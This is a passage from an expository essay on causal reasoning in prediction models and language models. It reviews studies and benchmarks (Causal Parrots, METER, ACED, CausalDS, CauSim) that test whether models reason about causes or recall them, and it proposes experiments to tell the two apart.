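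Choosing causal features would not prevent this error, because asthma is a cause of the outcome. It makes pneumonia more dangerous and also leads to the treatment that saves the patient. A list of causes that included asthma but omitted intensive care would lead to the same bad advice. A causal graph that includes the treatment helps because it shows that the records contain the wrong comparison. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the hospital still could not get the missing 20% from the graph, but it could see that the figure was missing.

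Nastl and Hardt also mention models trained on one hospital's records from 2001 and 2002, which became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. The models held up well when experts had grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The grouping may have captured causes, but it also ensured that a measurement kept its meaning when the software changed, which is a simpler explanation.

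### A dataset that could decide it

A decisive dataset would cover several domains in which the correlates' links to the outcome weaken by different amounts while the causes' effects stay the same. Suppose a health service wants to predict which patients arriving at its hospitals have bacterial pneumonia. The causes would include age, vaccination and recent infections in the household, and trials or long-term studies would have to confirm that the list was nearly complete. An antibiotic prescription from the family doctor would be a correlate, because doctors prescribe when they see symptoms. If regions tightened their prescribing rules by different amounts, the link between prescriptions and pneumonia would weaken more in some regions than in others, without any change in how people catch the disease.

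For such data, the causal theory predicts that a model using every feature should do better where the rules barely changed, and that the causal model should do better once the change passed some threshold, as in the example with X₁ and X₂. It also predicts that the full model should do better in regions where a new strain changed how often the same exposure leads to pneumonia. As in the test proposed for IRM, researchers would have to fix everything in advance, including how they sorted the features.

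They should also train a third model on everything except the prescriptions. If this model matched the causal model where the rules had changed most and beat it elsewhere, the causal model's benefit would come from knowing which single cue had become unreliable, and the other correlates would be worth keeping. To learn how often such changes happen, the health service could run all three models in every hospital that joined over several years, including those where nothing went wrong.

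## How well do language models reason about causes?

Nastl and Hardt needed published research and a doctor's advice to decide which columns in their tables were causes. A language model is trained on a great deal of such research, so it can often generate correct causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer or that an X-ray marker does not cause pneumonia. But new conditions raise questions that nobody has answered in writing, and a model would have to infer those answers.

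### Telling reasoning from recall

We can use the two invented hospitals to test a language model. We describe them, say that the markers are harmless, and ask how common pneumonia would be if both hospitals used marker A. Then we switch to the rival story, in which marker A is a token that inflames the lungs, and ask again. The correct answer changes from 25% to 40%, but a model that only repeats what people usually say about X-ray markers would still answer 25%.

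When testers alter a fact in this way, memory and reasoning lead to different answers. Testers can also replace familiar terms with invented ones, so that the model has no facts to recall, although the problem may still follow a pattern it learned in training. Or they can create a new system and let the model run experiments on it. No text contains the answer in that case, but the model may have learned a standard procedure for finding it.

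For CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning …”*, researchers swapped the meanings of symbols such as plus and minus in computer programs, explained the change, and asked 11 models what the programs would do. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did reliably well, and it failed when the programs became more complex. Although the test was not about causes, answering a counterfactual question similarly requires a model to apply a stated assumption that contradicts what it has learned.

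### The causal parrots dispute

Early assessments in 2023 were fairly favourable. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, thought that the models could use existing causal knowledge to answer questions, as a group of experts might, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that these questions were simple, typically giving one premise and asking what would have happened without it.

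*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers the less flattering explanation that language models can pick up the results of other people's experiments by learning which words go together. For example, a researcher could find out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the results, whereas a language model learns it from text such as Wikipedia.

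They expressed this idea with structural causal models. One model describes the world, for example how altitude affects temperature. A second, which they call a meta model, includes facts about the first as variables, such as a written statement that altitude is a cause of temperature. Someone who only observes the second model can answer questions about interventions in the first. This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, for the same reason Pearl now gives about text.

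Zečević and colleagues also made the stronger conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating that fact reduced the training error. They admitted that proving this was impractical because they would have to identify the source of each fact.

Their own tests gave the conjecture mixed support. In one, models were given chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. Three older models got between 20% and 50% of the 20 questions right. GPT-4 got all of them right, but an earlier version of the questions had been online before its training.

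Another test asked six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. Guessing would get all six right only once in 64 attempts on average. On nine similar questions that mentioned real events, GPT-4 made two mistakes. It sometimes relied on outside knowledge instead of the statements in the question.

Six questions are few, but they are evidence against the strong conjecture, because GPT-4's training text is unlikely to have covered what a Quab causes. Defenders could widen the conjecture to say that GPT-4 learned the general rule for causal chains from text, but applying a general rule to unfamiliar things is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

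Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two more demanding tests in 2023. In Corr2Cause, a model reads a list of correlations and decides whether a causal claim follows, much as we inferred two arrows from the pattern of allergies, infections and coughs. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), 17 models, including GPT-4, did about as well as guessing. Models trained on these problems failed when the problems changed. The other test, CLadder, supplies the probabilities needed for each answer, so the model has to calculate the answer instead of recalling a fact.

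### Reasoning from a written account

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,145 passages, with three multiple-choice questions about each. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours. The first question is what starved the heart muscle of blood, the second is what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and the third is whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first examination. These questions only loosely match Pearl's ladder, because the first is about a cause that the passage states or implies, not a correlation.

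To prevent models from relying on memory, the researchers asked three models about each pair of events without showing them the passage. They kept only the pairs for which all three reported no causal link. The table gives accuracy when the models were given no worked examples.

| | Finding causes | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
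| Qwen3-Next (Thinking) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

With a few worked examples, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.5% on counterfactuals, still well below the human score. The small Qwen3-4B was nearly as good as the large models at finding causes but about 30 points behind the best model on counterfactuals. Finding a stated cause mostly requires reading the passage, which usually doesn't contain the answer to a counterfactual question.

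Half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong counterfactual answers contained information that the passage did not support, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question. The model could make both kinds of mistake by relying on patterns from its training instead of the passage. Li and colleagues raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 4.6 points just by repeating the relevant parts of the passage in the prompt, so some errors came from poor use of the text rather than poor causal reasoning.

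The filter may also make models look worse than they would on ordinary passages, because it selected causal links that contradicted the models' predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and most of the answers, although people checked them. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

Longer counterfactuals are harder to mark because they have no single correct answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of causes and effects, checked whether the text of the answer supported each arrow, and then marked the answer against a list of things that a good explanation should cover. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.1.

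It is hard to tell how low these scores are without knowing how people would score. A coherent story also earns credit in the first half of the mark, even if it is false. GPT-5.4's marks correlated well with people's (0.83, compared with 0.94 between two people), though it might give higher marks to answers from its own family of models.

Among answers that scored below 60, 49% of GPT-5.5's and 60% to 70% of the other models' left out a step between a cause and its supposed effect. Some of these weak answers (14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the others') also departed from the premise, for instance by assuming something that is true only in the real world. We would expect this second mistake from a model that partly repeats what it has read. The test is from August and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

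### Finding causes by experiment

A model can't look up the behaviour of a system that someone has just invented. Precup compared models with adults on a cause-finding game in which the player has to find out which of four objects are "nexioms", the ones that switch on a machine, and whether one nexiom is enough or all must be present. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, the player starts with 32 explanations. Each test has two possible results, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests.

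GPT-5 found the rule and the objects in all 24 trials in which one nexiom was enough, compared with 48 of 51 adults. When all the nexioms had to be present, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials and adults in 34 of 51. Both needed about ten or eleven tests when they succeeded. Older and smaller models were much worse at the second rule, with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeding in ten trials and DeepSeek's chat model in one.

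Precup emphasises that even strong models generally did worse than the top human players, but those players were defined as the ones with perfect scores. GPT-5 did well compared with a typical adult. It could not have reproduced the answers from memory, although its training data may have included descriptions of similar games. The study did not test any newer models.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder problem. The output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other production system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can measure the system as it runs, change any of about 25 controls, and write code to analyse the results. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

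A model succeeds if it explains the cause correctly and its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each succeeded in less than 4%.

In about 90% of attempts, the two GPT-6 models tested a control that affected the cause and moved it in the helpful direction, but they found a combination and dose that worked in only about half. When two independent causes had each contributed to the loss, no model repaired more than 6% of the systems. Some of the difficulty was memory, because each model saw only its latest result and its own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its success rate from 41% in its first run to 56%.

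A simple program found a working repair in 51% of the systems, almost matching the best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 53%. The program measured each system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, and tested them. It had a more convenient way of requesting experiments and kept all its data, so the comparison slightly favours it. Still, a language model that repairs such a system may only be following a good routine, without a detailed causal model of the system.

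Choosing what to investigate also seems to be a separate skill from answering a causal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never repaired a failing system, but it got up to 90% of tasks right in another part of the test, where the task named the comparison or decision that mattered. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got no more than 77% of those tasks right.

### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Some causal questions cannot be answered from the available data, and the right response is to say so. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on such questions. Each problem includes a table of simulated data and a story that describes what affects what. The models can write and run code.

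In one story, farmers irrigate only if they get a large enough subsidy and their subsoil lets water through. Permeable soil also erodes less, and nobody has measured permeability. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so comparing fields with large and small subsidies can reveal irrigation's effect on the fields where the subsidy changed whether the farmer irrigated. But fields with impermeable soil are never irrigated, so the data can't show how irrigation would affect them. The average effect over all fields is therefore not identifiable without another assumption.

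All the models worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in how well they judged whether the graph and data were enough to answer the question. Their most common reasoning error was to treat an effect as identifiable when it was not, usually because of a variable like the subsidy. Leban and colleagues report that some models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but correctly declined to answer only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

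GPT-6 Astra was best at these decisions. On the more realistic of two exams, it passed 96% of the tasks that had a right-or-wrong answer, compared with 59% for Gemma 4 26B, the weakest model. On a harder exam, Astra passed 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85%. But all the models were overconfident about their numerical estimates. The ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less often, and three quarters of the ranges that missed it were centred correctly but too narrow.

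These results do not seem to depend on the models recognising familiar causes. Scores were stable when the researchers changed the story and the variables' names but kept the problem the same. However, the researchers stated the causal relations in the story, and a hospital's records do not include them. Neither this test nor the repair test included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Training on simulated causes

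If models reason poorly about causes, we could train them on more causal problems. We can't observe the answer to a counterfactual question about a real event, but we can find the answer for a simulated event by running the simulation again with one thing changed.

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, had a language model write structural causal models as short programs, adding one variable at a time. Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues had already trained models on counterfactuals in code in 2025, but with graphs from fixed templates. Many of the new programs use nonsense names. Suppose one contains the rule

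wexo = 2 · dral + noise

and we observe that dral is 3 and wexo is 7. The noise must have been 1. If dral had been 5 and the noise the same, wexo would have been 11. A counterfactual question always takes these three steps: infer the hidden values, make the change, and run the program again.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in rounds. The model attempted questions about programs with two variables, the researchers checked its answers by running the programs, and they trained it further on its own correct solutions. They repeated this with four, six and eight variables, then tested the model on new programs with up to ten variables, whose names were either nonsense or medical terms. An answer counted as correct only if it gave every variable's value correctly.

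| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training raised accuracy by about 24 points on the nonsense programs and by about 13 on the medical ones, so only about half of the gain carried over to a new subject. Every model without this training did better on the medical programs than on the nonsense ones, so the medical programs were not harder in general. Only the trained model did worse on them. Much as in Corr2Cause, some of what it learned must have been specific to the training problems, though here a substantial part carried over.

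The training also helped on four sets of problems from other sources, and on the medical systems when Astorga and colleagues described them in ordinary language instead of code. For the ordinary-language versions, training on code worked better than training on descriptions of nonsense systems, and training first on code and then on descriptions worked best.

The gains may not come entirely from better causal reasoning. Answering these questions requires following a program accurately through many steps, and practice at that could help with any program. It is also unclear how much GPT-5.5 relies on memory, because its higher accuracy on the medical programs could come from familiar words or from simpler rules.

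### Using causal software as a tool

Astorga and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the programs, and a language model with access to a computer can do the same. Once someone has written down the whole causal model, there is little reason to make a language model calculate the answer without running the program.

Leban and colleagues used two existing programs, DoWhy and y0, to check which effects in their test were identifiable. The models almost always recovered the graph, so they could have avoided many of their false claims by passing it to such a program. This combination of a language model and a program resembles the one Pearl recommends.

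The software would not help a model that gave it the wrong graph, and in practice there may be no story that spells the graph out. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) tests this situation with 744 published studies of real policies, such as tax reforms. The model reads about a policy and has to design a study of its effects, choosing the method and assumptions. GPT-5.1, the best model, scored 0.578 out of 1 and matched the published study's choice of statistical model only 49.3% of the time.

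The researchers then divided the work among several copies of a language model. Some proposed a theory and a method, others wrote and ran the analysis, and another criticised the result. This improved scores by up to 25.1%. However, the analysis used simulated data, which can reveal a mistake in the code but not a false assumption about a real tax reform. The scores also depend on agreement with the original authors, whose design may not be the only sound one.

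### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The strictest version of the parrot view, that models only repeat causal facts, is hard to reconcile with the experiments, because GPT-5 identified new nexioms and GPT-6 Astra repaired systems whose controls had random roles. A weaker and more plausible version is that models have learned general routines from text, such as testing one control at a time, but still rely on familiar facts when they are available. This would explain both the drift back to real-world facts in counterfactual answers and the failures on systems with two separate causes, where testing one control at a time is not enough.

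On the other view, language models build a causal model of the system they are given, and fail mainly because they lose track of evidence or run out of experiments. Two results support this view. GPT-6 Astra improved when it had a full history, and scores stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the names.

Researchers could compare the two views by making three versions of each simulated system from the repair test, all with the same equations and data. The first version would name the variables to fit the real world, so that water helps plants grow. The second would give the same names opposite roles, and the third would use nonsense names. A model that reasons only from the evidence should do equally well on all three. A model that relies on remembered facts should do best on the first and worst on the second, and the gap between those two scores would measure how much it relies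 on them.

The researchers should test the simple program too, because it ignores names. To tell whether a language model is using a causal model or just following a routine, they would include systems in which testing controls one at a time fails but someone with the right causal model could still find the repair within 15 experiments. A language model that beat the program on those systems would be doing more than testing controls one at a time.

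Causal training needs a similar comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on simulated interventions and counterfactuals, and another on the same number of ordinary programming problems that take as many steps. They could then test both copies on medical descriptions that neither had seen. If both improved equally, the training would have taught them to follow programs, not to reason about causes.
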